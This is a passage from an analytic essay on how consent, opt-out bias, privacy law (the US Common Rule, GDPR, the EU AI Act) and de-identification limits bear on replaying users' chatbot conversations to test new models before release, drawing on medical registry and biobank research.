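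Refusals explain only part of the gap. *Variation in recruitment across sites in a consent-based clinical data registry* (Willison, Kapral and colleagues, 2006) examined how 20 hospitals recruited patients in the second half of 2002. Nurses approached 70% of eligible patients and enrolled 72% of those they approached, or about half of all eligible patients. About a tenth of the patients they did not enrol had died before a nurse could ask them. Patients had to survive long enough to be asked, so the recruitment procedure itself made the enrolled group look healthier than eligible patients as a whole.

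Only 17% of the patients nurses approached refused, but the refusal rate ranged from 5% to 75% between hospitals. Patients' views probably don't vary that much from one hospital to another, so the way staff asked must have mattered a good deal. A chat company that redesigns its privacy settings could likewise change whose conversations are in its logs.

Kho, Duffett and colleagues (2009), in *Written informed consent and selection bias in observational studies using medical records*, reviewed 17 studies that had asked a total of 161,604 eligible patients for access to their records. Overall, 66.9% agreed, with rates from 36.6% to 92.9% in individual studies. Participants often differed from non-participants in age, sex, race, income or education, but in no consistent direction. All six studies that compared health found a difference. Participants had more disability or illness than non-participants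 in two of these studies and less disability in another two.

*REPRESENT* (Bosmani, Carboni and colleagues, 2023) also found a different pattern from the stroke registry's. It covered 44,819 former patients of Geneva's university hospital, which had asked them by post to let researchers use their records. Only 23% signed the consent form, about 6% refused, and most of the rest never answered. Patients who signed were more likely to have cancer than those who did not answer (7.6% against 4.2%), but less likely to have a record of drug abuse (1.5% against 2.0%) or dementia (1.4% against 2.0%). Among French speakers, 29% signed, compared with 15% of patients for whom the hospital had no translation.

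The hospital's data policy did not allow Bosmani and colleagues to study the patients who had actively refused. A chat company has the same problem, since respecting a refusal may mean giving up the data needed to check whether refusals distort the results.

Zheng and colleagues were able to study people who had declined to join a study. They examined 2,202 veterans having their first prostate biopsy in Durham, North Carolina. An ethics board had allowed the researchers to use all the men's medical records without written consent. The hospital had separately invited the men to join a study that did require written consent. Of the 1,238 who consented, 58% had cancer, compared with 69% of the 964 who did not.

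After adjusting for age and other factors, the paper reports an odds ratio of 0.41, meaning the odds of having cancer were 59% lower among men who consented. This is hard to reconcile with the separate ratios of 0.53 for non-Black patients and 0.78 for Black patients, because an overall ratio would normally fall between them. The raw percentages are probably a safer guide. The other study also involved giving blood and filling in questionnaires, so some men may have declined because of the needle or the time rather than privacy concerns.

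These studies show that consent bias can be large, but their results can't be used to correct for it in chat logs. Most of the studies asked people to opt in, so they missed everyone who ignored the request. A chat service with an opt-out setting keeps the conversations of everyone who does nothing, so it will probably lose a much smaller share. But people who opt out do so deliberately, and may differ more from the average than people who forgot to return a form.

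### UK Biobank's healthy volunteers

UK Biobank holds health data and biological samples from about 500,000 people who joined between 2006 and 2010. *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* (Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues, 2017) reports that 5.45% of the 9.2 million people invited took part. Participation was 8.3% in the least deprived areas and 3.1% in the most deprived. Among men aged 45 to 54, 15% of participants smoked, compared with 22% in a national survey. At ages 70 to 74, death rates among participants were 46.2% lower for men and 55.5% lower for women than in the general population.

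An estimate of the national death rate based on these volunteers would therefore be wrong by about half. Fry and colleagues argue that researchers can still use UK Biobank to study, for example, how smoking relates to disease, because such relationships may hold widely even if the participants are not typical.

van Alten, Domingue and colleagues (2024), in *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, tested this argument against the 2011 census. They compared 21 relationships between pairs of characteristics, such as employment and health, in UK Biobank and among census respondents who would have been eligible to join. All 21 differed, and a few even had the opposite sign. In the census, people born before 1950 were more likely than younger people to report poor health, but in UK Biobank they were slightly less likely to. Older people in poor health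 had perhaps been especially unlikely to volunteer.

### A fault that the log does not show

Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's traffic comes from people who have opted out. Bad replies occur at a rate of 10 per 100,000 in the visible traffic and 30 per 100,000 in the hidden traffic. An update then doubles the hidden rate and leaves the visible rate unchanged:

| Bad replies per 100,000 | Old model | New model |
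|---|---|---|
| Visible traffic (80%) | 10 | 10 |
| Hidden traffic (20%) | 30 | 60 |
| All traffic | 14 | 20 |

The last row is an average weighted by traffic. If h is the hidden share, v the visible rate and u the hidden rate, then

true rate = (1 − h) × v + h × u

For the old model, this gives 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14. A perfect replay of the visible conversations would show no change, even though bad replies rise from 14,000 to 20,000 per hundred million.

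Checking the forecast after release would not expose the fault. Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with real conversations selected under the same exclusions. In this example, the forecast and the measured rate would both be 10, and the company would conclude that its method had worked. OpenAI's published checks therefore provide no evidence about users who opt out.

A change in who opts out can also look like a change in the model. If half of the hidden traffic became visible, the visible rate would rise from 10 to about 12 per 100,000 even if the model stayed the same. Williams and colleagues mention privacy updates as one reason old prefixes may not match later traffic.

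A company that can't measure the hidden rate can still calculate how high it would have to be to change the decision. If the company won't release a model with more than 15 bad replies per 100,000 overall, and the visible rate is 10, the hidden rate would have to exceed 35 to block the release. The company can then judge whether a hidden rate 3.5 times the visible one is plausible. It may well be for faults that occur mostly in very private conversations.

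### Three ways to fill the gap

Reweighting gives extra weight to conversations that are under-represented in the sample. If Spanish conversations make up 5% of the sample but 10% of all traffic, each one counts double. When van Alten and colleagues weighted UK Biobank's volunteers to match the census, they removed an average of 87% of the bias in relationships between yes-or-no characteristics. They could check this only for characteristics that the census also records, and they had used most of these to set the weights. When they set the weights without using either characteristic in a relationship, they still removed about 69% of the bias.

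Weighting makes estimates less precise because a few people count for many. *Participation bias in the UK Biobank distorts genetic associations and downstream analyses* (2023) weighted the volunteers to match a national health survey, which gave some of them 50 times the average weight. Van Alten and colleagues estimated that UK Biobank's 491,268 usable records provided only as much information as a representative sample of about 157,000, or 32% as many. With the same loss, a replay would need about 730,000 replies per model, instead of 235,000, to detect a rise from 10 to 20 per 100,000. A chat company would probably lose less information, because its visible users are a much larger share of the total.

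A more serious limitation is that weighting assumes visible and hidden conversations with the same recorded characteristics fail equally often. Weighting by country, language and length of conversation would not help if hidden conversations failed more often because people had opted out before discussing abuse. To correct for this, a company would have to know what the hidden conversations were about, which it could not learn without analysing them.

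Another remedy is to recruit the people who are missing. Kho and colleagues suggest collecting a few key facts about everyone eligible, comparing participants with non-participants while the study is running, and directing recruitment towards groups that consent less often. A chat company could similarly invite speakers of under-represented languages to contribute conversations.

Recruiting more people from a missing group works best when they are missing because nobody reached them. In the stroke registry, hospitals whose emergency departments helped with recruitment approached 80.5% of eligible patients, compared with about 67% elsewhere. Recruitment is less useful when people object to the use of their data, since those who agree would be the ones who object least. Van Alten and colleagues warn that recruiting extra members of a group helps only if the recruits represent that group. Repeatedly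 asking people who have already said no would also undermine the choice the setting gives them.

The most direct way to detect a fault hidden in the excluded conversations would be to measure them only in aggregate. Software in the live service would run the grader on these conversations and keep only the totals, so nobody would read the text and no copy would remain. To detect a doubling from 30 to 60 bad replies per 100,000, the software would have to grade about 78,500 replies from each model in these conversations.

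This would find the fault only after release. To find it earlier, the company could have the new model write a second reply to each excluded message as it arrived, grade that reply and delete it without showing it to the user. Some people who opted out would probably object to this too, even if no employee saw their messages.

Nobody could read the flagged replies to check for false alarms, either. If the total doubled, the new model might be worse, or the grader might be wrongly flagging replies because of their style. Very small totals could reveal something about a particular person, so the company would have to withhold them or combine them with others.

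### Ranking two models with a biased sample

Missing conversations may distort a comparison of two models less than an estimate of either model's failure rate. Some health research supports using a biased sample for this more modest purpose. *Exploring health in the UK Biobank* cites a comparison of the Biobank with 18 other long-term studies, in which risk factors had effects in similar directions but of different sizes.

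But comparisons based on biased samples can be wrong. Chiolero describes a survey of American Facebook users that received about 250,000 responses a week in early 2021 and overestimated COVID-19 vaccination by 17 percentage points. It also tracked changes over time poorly, and its ranking of the states agreed only weakly with official figures. A carefully designed online panel with about 1,000 responses a week came close to the official national figure.

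For two models, the condition follows from the earlier formula:

true change = (1 − h) × visible change + h × hidden change

If the rate of bad replies changes in the same direction in visible and hidden traffic, the visible sample ranks the old and new models correctly. If the rates change in opposite directions, the ranking is still correct as long as the hidden change is less than (1 − h)/h times the visible one, where h is the hidden share of traffic. With 20% of traffic hidden, that multiple is four, so if the new model produces 5 fewer bad replies per 100,000 in visible traffic, the hidden rate would have to rise by more than 20 per 100,000 to make it worse overall. With half of traffic hidden, a rise of more than 5 per 100,000 would be enough.

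A ranking is therefore fairly reliable when the visible difference is large and few people opt out. It is also reliable when an update changes the rates in both groups by the same proportion. If the rates had doubled from 10 to 20 in the visible traffic and from 30 to 60 in the hidden traffic, the log would have shown the doubling correctly, but not the true rates. A small visible difference, or none, is much weaker evidence.

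The company can't measure the update's effect on missing conversations, but it can check whether the effect is similar across the different kinds of conversation it has. If the new model is better in every language, on every subject and in both short and long conversations, it is probably better in the missing conversations too. If the results are mixed, which model ranks higher may depend on which conversations are missing.

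Suppose the new model's failures fall from 10 to 8 per 100,000 in practical conversations but rise from 20 to 40 in personal ones. If personal conversations make up 5% of the log, the overall rate falls by 0.9 per 100,000. If they make up 15% of all traffic, because many people keep such conversations private, the true rate rises by 1.3. If personal conversations fail equally often in the visible and hidden traffic, the company could correct the estimate without grading any hidden replies, but would have to know how common personal conversations are among all its users.

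## When conversations may be reused without asking again

When people opt out, the test loses their conversations, so a company has a safety reason not to ask them at all. The argument for reusing conversations without new consent has five premises:

- Replay affects no user, because the new replies go only to a grader.
- The conversations already exist, so the company collects nothing new.
- The company removes users' identities first.
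- Everyone who uses the chatbot benefits from a safer model.
- Asking every user before every test would be impractical.

If all five conditions are true, asking again would protect nobody and could hide faults. Medical researchers have long used similar reasoning to justify studying old patient records.

Replay spares users the new model's mistakes, but it creates another copy of their private conversations that could leak. An employee who checks a flagged reply also reads the user's earlier messages. If the new model can search the web during the test, it could send details from a conversation to an outside site. People may also reasonably object to strangers reading their private conversations, even if no harm follows.

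The fact that the data already exist matters less than it seems. *FAQs from Applicants*, a set of answers about US research rules, explains that under the federal Office for Human Research Protections' interpretation, investigators "obtain" identifiable records when they study them, even if they already hold them. The logs also exist partly because the company chose to keep them. If it keeps them longer to test future models, testing adds to the data it holds.

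People benefit if the company acts on the results, but not equally. Someone who has stopped using the chatbot contributes to the test and gets nothing back, while the company gains a better product to sell.

Hospitals have a stronger case than chat companies for saying that asking again is impractical. Researchers using twenty-year-old records may be unable to find the patients, but a chat company can show people a message the next time they log in. Asking about each test would be tiresome, though the company could ask once about testing in general. Asking does bias the sample, but if that were reason enough not to ask, it would also justify overriding any refusal.

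Protecting users therefore depends mostly on removing identities. If nobody could connect a conversation with its writer, a leak would do much less harm and a curious employee would learn little about anyone in particular. This step is very important under both American and European rules, but they set different standards for deciding whether identities have been removed.

### Research or quality control

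The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A hospital that counts its own infections in order to reduce them is doing quality control, but it is doing research if it uses the same records to test a hypothesis about infections in general. Publishing an account of a quality control project does not make it research if the hospital did not design it as research.

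By this definition, a company that replays conversations only to decide whether to release its next model is doing quality control. OpenAI's study of Deployment Simulation is harder to classify. Its preregistered hypotheses and published results look like research, and OpenAI presents the method as useful to other laboratories and outside evaluators. Yet the first forecasts were about a model the company was about to release, and an internal test could have used the same conversations, software and graders.

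For the people who wrote the conversations, a published study is almost identical to an unpublished one. Treating the two differently can also create a bad incentive. If only published studies required ethics review, a company could avoid review by keeping its studies secret. Users would be no better protected, and outsiders would know less about the model.

### What the Common Rule exempts

If the Common Rule did apply to OpenAI's study, researchers could reuse identifiable private information without consent if they met one of several conditions, which the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)* reproduces. Under the most relevant condition, the investigator must record the information so that nobody can readily identify people from it, and must not contact or re-identify them.

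OpenAI automatically removed account-linked identifiers and identifiable information before running its evaluations, so the study would probably qualify. Some projects fall outside the rule altogether. According to guidance from the US health department (HHS, 2018), secondary research that uses only coded information, in which a code replaces the name, does not involve human subjects under certain limited conditions.

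Under the ban on contact, a researcher who comes across someone in danger while checking a replay could not warn that person. The conversation is usually weeks old by then, so a company that wants to help people in crisis has to look for them in the live service.

A study that does not qualify for an exemption may still go ahead without consent if an ethics board grants a waiver. The board must find, among other things, that the research poses no more than minimal risk and could not practicably be done without the waiver. OpenAI would find the second point hard to prove, because it completed its study using only data from people whose settings allow model improvement.

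These conditions rarely apply to a chat company. The Common Rule covers research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and research at institutions that have promised to follow it. A company testing its own product with its own money is usually not covered. Maryland is one exception, because state law there extends the rule to all research on people. Elsewhere in the United States, the company mainly has to follow privacy law, consumer law and its own published policies.

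### Experiments on users and tests on their words

An experiment at Facebook made the limits of the Common Rule widely known. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes how the company changed what 689,003 people saw in their news feeds for a week in January 2012. It hid some posts with positive words from one group and some posts with negative words from another. People who saw fewer positive posts then used slightly fewer positive words, a decrease of about 0.1%.

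Facebook had not asked the participants for consent. The paper treated their acceptance of the company's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, decided that its ethics board did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. It acknowledged that a private company had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but said the study might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining consent and letting participants opt out.

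Replaying past conversations changes nothing that users see, so it avoids what caused most of the outcry over the Facebook study. In that study, a person who was already depressed could have received a gloomier feed. A live A/B test of a new chatbot is much closer to the Facebook study, and a company that replaces informative replays with live tests increases the risk to users.

Some objections to experiments may have little to do with risk. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019), Meyer, Heck and colleagues reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director wants doctors to follow a list of safety precautions. Some participants read that the director would print the list on every doctor's badge, others that the director would display it on posters, and others that the director would try both methods on randomly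 chosen patients and keep the better one. People mostly approved of the badges and the posters, but many objected to the experiment comparing them.

Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disputed this in *Critical Condition* (2020). In their studies, people disliked a company's experiment no more than the worse of the two policies it tested. Meyer's group replied with further studies in which many participants rated an experiment below both policies. The effect seems to depend on the scenario and on how researchers measure it.

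Either way, these findings defend live tests better than they defend replay. If a company is going to give everyone an untested model anyway, giving it to 1% of users first is hardly worse. But Meyer and colleagues asked people about being assigned to a policy, and people who object to replay will probably object that a company is using private words for a purpose the writer did not intend. Evidence that people object irrationally to randomisation does not answer that complaint.

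### A duty to contribute

Some medical ethicists argue that it is a mistake to separate research from ordinary care. In *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013) propose judging each activity by its effects on patients, whether it is called research or care. They argue that hospitals should learn continuously from the care they give. Their framework's seven obligations include respecting patients' rights, giving each patient the best care, avoiding extra risks and burdens, and reducing unjust inequalities in health.

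The most controversial obligation Faden and colleagues propose is that patients should contribute to learning, because they benefit from what doctors learned from earlier patients. The duty is limited, and would be easiest to invoke for a study of existing records and hardest for a trial that changes someone's treatment.

Critics doubt that low risk is enough to justify skipping consent. In *Informed Consent for Pragmatic Trials*, Kim and Miller (2014) proposed that doctors running trials of two standard treatments explain the trial briefly during an ordinary appointment, ask for a spoken answer and note it in the record. This removes much of the paperwork but leaves patients free to refuse. The closest equivalent for a chatbot would be a short, plainly worded question on the screen instead of a paragraph in a privacy policy.

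The learning-system view fits replay well in one respect, because a company that updates its model every few months without learning from past failures will hurt people it could have protected. The duty to contribute is harder to apply to chatbot users. Doctors have professional obligations to their patients, and medical knowledge usually reaches patients everywhere, but a chat company owes its users much less and may keep what it learns secret. The case for a duty would be stronger if the company published its results, let outsiders check them and committed to acting on them. Even then, people who wrote to a chatbot about a divorce might reasonably feel that they owe the company nothing beyond what they paid for the service.

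### Compatible purposes in European law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to universities and private companies, including foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. It therefore covers much that the Common Rule does not. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for every use of personal data, whether or not the use counts as research.

The GDPR lets a company collect personal data only for specified purposes and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. To judge compatibility, the company considers how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one, the context in which people gave the data, how sensitive the data are, the possible consequences for those people, and which safeguards apply. Testing the next version of the same chatbot is closely linked to providing the chatbot, and replaying conversations has few direct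 consequences for users. The context and sensitivity of the data count against reuse, since people often write to a chatbot as they would to someone they trust.

If the company reuses data for scientific research, the GDPR presumes that the new purpose is compatible with the original one. Article 89 requires safeguards, such as using no more data than necessary and removing identifying details where the research allows it. Classifying a project as research tends to add duties in the United States and relax some of them in Europe.

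The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* for consultation in April 2026. The draft lists six factors for deciding whether a project counts as scientific research. A project that meets all six is presumed to be research, and any other project needs a justification. One of the board's examples of research is a start-up's study of bias in AI models, done with a university, submitted to ethical review and published. A retailer's internal analysis of its customers for marketing would not qualify.

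Most replays fall somewhere between these examples:

| Factor | OpenAI's published study | A typical unpublished replay |
|---|---|---|
| Methodical approach | Yes, with hypotheses and preregistered forecasts | Usually |
| Ethical standards | Privacy safeguards, but the announcement mentions no ethics review | Depends on the company |
| Results that others can check | Partly, since outsiders cannot see the conversations | No |
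| Independent, qualified researchers | Qualified, but employed by the company whose models they test | Qualified, but rarely independent |
| Aim of adding to society's knowledge | Yes, along with a commercial aim | Mainly a commercial or safety aim |
| New knowledge, or a new use of old knowledge | Yes | Sometimes |

OpenAI could make a good case for its study, but routine release testing would probably have to pass the ordinary compatibility test.

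Compatibility is also separate from the legal ground for replay, which is most likely legitimate interests. To rely on this ground, the company must have a lawful interest, need the data to pursue it, and show that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it. Preventing a chatbot from encouraging self-harm is plainly a legitimate interest. Need is harder to show, because the company must consider whether volunteers' conversations or invented ones would be enough. The EDPB gives genuine research significant weight when weighing these interests, even when a company does it for profit. People can object to the use, but this right has limits for research. The board's draft also accepts one-time consent to an area of research, with extra safeguards.

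### Health and other sensitive conversations

The GDPR has stricter rules for data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions, ethnic origin and a few other subjects. Companies may not use such data unless a listed exception applies, and neither legitimate interests nor the presumption in favour of research is one. If no EU or national law authorises the particular research, the company generally needs explicit consent. The exception for data that people have plainly made public does not cover private chats.

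The stricter rules for sensitive data affect the tests that matter most. To find out whether its new model gives worse answers about suicide, eating disorders or medication, a company needs conversations about those subjects. Even a random sample will include some people who mentioned an illness. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court held that when a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the stricter rules.

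National courts have sometimes applied this less strictly. In 2025 a court in Cologne refused to stop Meta from training its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts, even though some contained sensitive information. Private conversations are a harder case, and a company that relied on the Cologne decision for them would take a considerable risk.

Removing sensitive conversations would also distort the result. If a program removed every conversation that mentioned health, the replay would be easier to defend in court but would not test the model's medical advice. Explicit consent is therefore a safer basis than legitimate interests for reusing health conversations, although people who consent may differ from those who don't.

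### Pending changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed loosening these rules in November 2025, in its Digital Omnibus package. According to the European Parliament's summary, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, companies could rely on legitimate interests to train or operate AI systems. Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names that someone could still restore, would no longer be personal data for a company without the means to identify anyone.

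Member states opposed the new article on AI in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But on 21 October they agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of it, now called Article 88bis. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026), a German report on the text, explains that companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the ground of legitimate interests. That wording seems broad enough to cover replay.

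Sources disagree about how much the article would change. KIberblick reads it as confirming a legal ground that AI companies already use, and notes that the balancing test and the right to object would remain. noyb's *AI* (2026) argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail and that the promised safeguards merely repeat existing duties. KIberblick's reading fits the reference to legitimate interests better, because that ground has always included balancing. But a law that names AI development as a legitimate interest could encourage companies to assume they pass the balancing test.

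The exception for sensitive data would be narrow. Such data could remain in training data incidentally, but companies could not collect it on purpose and would have to delete any they found. If deletion were technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. If the same logic applied to testing, it might allow a random sample that happened to include conversations about illness, but it would hardly allow a set of model failures deliberately built from conversations about suicide.

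The member states also rejected the Commission's new definition of personal data, which EU privacy regulators had opposed, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. None of this was law in December 2026. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), and negotiations between the institutions will follow. The existing GDPR applies until any changes become law.

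### What the AI Act requires

The EU also has an AI Act, but it neither requires companies to replay conversations nor gives them permission to do so. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how they perform once they are on the market. High-risk systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a school. A general chatbot isn't high-risk merely because some people ask it for medical advice.

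Article 60 covers tests of many high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they are sold. The provider needs a plan and the approval of a national authority, and Article 61 requires informed consent from the people taking part. The Act defines such tests as taking place outside a laboratory or other simulated environment, so replay doesn't count. The law requires consent when an untested system acts on people, and replay, unlike Facebook's experiment, doesn't act on people.

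Article 55 is more relevant to the largest chat companies. It requires providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk to evaluate them by up-to-date methods, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and to track and report serious incidents. A company could replay conversations as part of its evaluation, but it would still need a legal ground under the GDPR to use them.

A reform of the AI Act that came into force in July 2026 widened permission to use personal data to find and correct bias. According to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*, the permission also covers systems outside the high-risk group, where the use is strictly necessary and proper safeguards exist. It could help a company check whether a new model treats people differently because of their ethnic origin, but it does not extend to safety tests in general.

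### Why removing names is not enough

De-identification means removing names, account links and other details that point to a person. Its best-known failure involved records much like conversation logs. In August 2006, the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 people for academic researchers to use. AOL had replaced each user's name with a number, but within days two New York Times reporters had identified user 4417749 as Thelma Arnold, a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town, several people who shared her surname, "numb fingers" and "60 single men".

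No single search gave her away, but together they left few candidates. If N people live in a place and a share p of them has each characteristic, the expected number of people who match every one is

N × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × …

provided that the characteristics are independent. Suppose that someone in a town of 10,000 mentions being a nurse (1 in 100), having twins (1 in 50) and having divorced recently (1 in 40). The expected number of matches is 10,000 / 200,000, or 0.05. Since the writer exists, there is probably nobody else in town who fits. A program that removes names and telephone numbers would leave all of this in place.

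Chatbot users also reveal personal information in tasks that do not look personal. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) studied WildChat, a public collection of conversations whose writers had agreed to publication in exchange for free use of a chatbot. The paper found identifying information in 48% of translation tasks and 16% of code-editing tasks. A person who pastes in a letter for translation also shares the names and addresses in it, including those of people who never agreed to publication. The paper also found sensitive disclosures, such as sexual preferences and drug use, that a search for identifying details would miss.

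Automatically removing personal details can give false confidence. In *A False Sense of Privacy* (2025), Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues used a commercial tool to remove personal details from medical texts, then tested how much an attacker with some outside information could still infer. The tool failed to protect 74% of the information. The texts were exam questions about patients, so the figure may not apply to real chats, but the reason for the failure does. The tool targeted names and numbers, but the revealing information was in the story.

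Language models have made it easier to identify people from conversations with the names removed. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) tested models with web search on interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published without names. The models linked six of 24 interviews to particular scientific works, revealing the works' authors and in some cases the interviewee. Scientists are unusually easy to identify because they publish what they work on, but a chatbot user who asks for help with a grant application or a company's accounts may be almost as easy to identify.

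*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on a larger scale, for instance by matching anonymous accounts on a technology forum with people's professional profiles. At best, the system found 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct. The best older method found almost none at that accuracy. The accounts in these tests often contained years of comments, so a single short conversation would usually be much safer. Long conversations, or several conversations that a shared code links to one person, are closer to the test data.

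The American exemption depends on whether anyone can "readily" ascertain an identity. A search that took an investigator days in 2006 may now take a model minutes, so a conversation that could have qualified then might not qualify today, even though the text and the rule are the same.

Europe's regulators look more closely at who holds the data. The EDPB's July draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), treats the same data as potentially anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Under its three proposed tests, nobody should be able to isolate one person's record, link it to information held elsewhere, or infer something about an individual from it. If the data fail any test, the organisation has to analyse further whether someone could be identified. Consultation on the draft closed on 30 October, as Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*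 (2026) notes.

A company running a replay will find the second test especially hard to pass, because it usually still has the original conversation under the user's account. It could search its records for a distinctive sentence from the de-identified copy and find the writer in seconds. For that company, the copy is probably still personal data, and the GDPR still applies. The same copy might be anonymous for an outside laboratory, but only if nothing in the text identifies anyone. The regulators also expect AI to keep making re-identification faster and cheaper, according to LexBlog's *EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), so an organisation will need to repeat the check over time.

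Removing more details would help privacy but could spoil the test. If a program deletes the user's age, the grader may not notice that the new model flirted with a 13-year-old. If it deletes the name of a medicine, nobody can tell whether the dose was dangerous. Replacing details with similar invented ones would keep more of the meaning, but a company would have to check that the replacements don't change how the model behaves. De-identification is worth doing because it makes casual recognition and some leaks less harmful, but it can't by itself justify using conversations that people have asked a company not to use.

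### What companies report doing

OpenAI removed identifiers, respected users' settings, and published only aggregate findings. Publishing only aggregates keeps readers of the study from seeing individual conversations, but it doesn't limit what employees can see. OpenAI's announcement also gives no error rate for the automatic removal of identifiers.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes stricter limits on reading conversations, though for a different kind of research. In a pilot, Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation group METR each studied about 250,000 conversations without seeing any of them. Claude reads each conversation and answers the researchers' questions, such as whether the assistant pushed back at any point. A program then groups similar answers and drops any group with too few people or conversations. Anthropic says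 that nobody, including its own staff, sees the underlying conversations when it uses this system for research.

Staff also checked every group description before release and removed or redacted 1.8% to 3.3% of them for each partner. Anthropic then asked specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify someone from the results, giving them two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits. They identified no users but linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source program. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

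This is better evidence than a company's assurance because outsiders tried to break the protection. But the exercise covered only what an outsider could learn from published summaries. Anthropic explicitly excluded its internal use of the system and the security of its own infrastructure. Those are the main risks in a replay, because the new model needs the full conversation rather than a summary.

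A company could apply the same restraint to replay by running the new model and the grader in a closed environment that blocks outside connections and shows staff only totals. Staff could then check the grader only on conversations that users had deliberately shared for review, so they might miss mistakes it makes on the private ones.

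## Broad consent: what biobanks teach about agreeing to unknown uses

A company can ask people in advance whether it may reuse their conversations, but it then has to describe uses it may not have thought of yet. Biobanks, which store blood, tissue and health records for research, faced this problem first. A donor gives a sample once, and researchers may use it for decades in studies nobody could have described at the start. UK Biobank's volunteers, for example, signed their consent forms before COVID-19 existed and later contributed to research on it.

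Chat users are in a similar position to biobank donors. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medicine in March can't know which model the company will test on that conversation in November, or which faults it will look for.

### Kinds of consent

Suppose that a woman gives blood for a study of diabetes. Ten years later half of the tube is still in the freezer, and another team wants to use it to study alcohol addiction. Whether the team may do so depends on the kind of consent she gave:

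| Kind of consent | What she agreed to | May the new team use her blood? |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | The diabetes study and nothing else | Only if it asks her again |
| Broad | Future medical research, under stated safeguards | Yes, if an ethics committee approves the study |
| Blanket | Any use at all | Yes |
| Tiered | The subjects she ticked on a list | Only if she ticked addiction |
| Dynamic | Whatever she last chose on a website or app | It depends on her current choice, which may be to decide each time |

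These meanings roughly follow *Public Attitudes toward Biobanking of Human Biological Material for Research Purposes*, a literature review, but writers use the words loosely. "Blanket" and "broad" cause the most confusion, since some surveys use "blanket" for consent even when a committee would review every study.

### The case for asking once

In 2006 the Swedish ethicist Mats Hansson and colleagues argued that broad consent is valid if the biobank handles information safely, donors can withdraw, and an ethics board approves new studies. In his 2008 review of the debate, *Ethics and biobanks*, Hansson found that broad consent was becoming the generally preferred solution.

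In *Can Broad Consent be Informed Consent?* (2011), the philosopher Mark Sheehan defended broad consent by arguing that broad and specific consent are different choices, either of which can be informed. Someone who asks a friend to order dinner for both of them makes a real decision without knowing what will arrive. To make it well, they need to know who will choose and within what limits.

A workshop at the US National Institutes of Health reached a similar conclusion, which Christine Grady and others published in 2015. Under their proposal, as described in Medical Xpress' *Workshop on the use of biospecimens calls for broad initial consent* (2015), donors would give broad consent when a biobank collects their samples. An oversight body would then check whether each new study fits that consent and the donors' values, and the biobank would keep donors informed about its work. A website could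 let donors follow the research, comment on it and opt out.

The workshop's reasons for asking for consent apply even when the risk is tiny. Asking shows respect, gives people control over whether researchers use their samples, lets them judge the risks for themselves and decide whether they support the research, and makes the public more likely to trust it. Grady and colleagues also cited surveys of more than 100,000 people worldwide. Most respondents wanted a say in whether researchers used their tissue but cared less about which study used it, unless the research was commercial or controversial.

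### Whether it is consent at all

Hofmann (2009), in *Broadening consent—and diluting ethics?*, called the usual arguments for broad consent flawed. Those arguments are that the research has large benefits, that its risks are low, that biobanks already work this way, and that broad consent respects autonomy. The first three could be true even if nobody had agreed to anything, so they support research without consent just as well. Only the autonomy argument gives a reason to think that a donor who signs a broad form has really consented.

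That argument is difficult because a biobank can't tell donors about risks and benefits it doesn't yet know. In *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, Caulfield and Murdoch (2017) cite a review of Canadian law that concluded that broad consent does not seem to meet the legal and ethical requirements for informing people. They also point out that biobanks moved away from specific consent mainly because asking again was slow and expensive, a reason that weakens as electronic contact gets cheaper.

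The dispute is about whether knowing the procedure can replace knowing the use. It probably can if people can roughly predict what the procedure will allow. A donor who agrees to medical research under an ethics committee would not be surprised by a study of heart disease, but might be very surprised to learn that a laboratory had turned donated cells into human brain organoids, small pieces of tissue that develop some of the structure and function of a brain. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (2025) reports that many people in Japan oppose broad consent for this work. Even if an ethics committee approved such a study, the donor's consent would be no better informed.

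### Asking again over time

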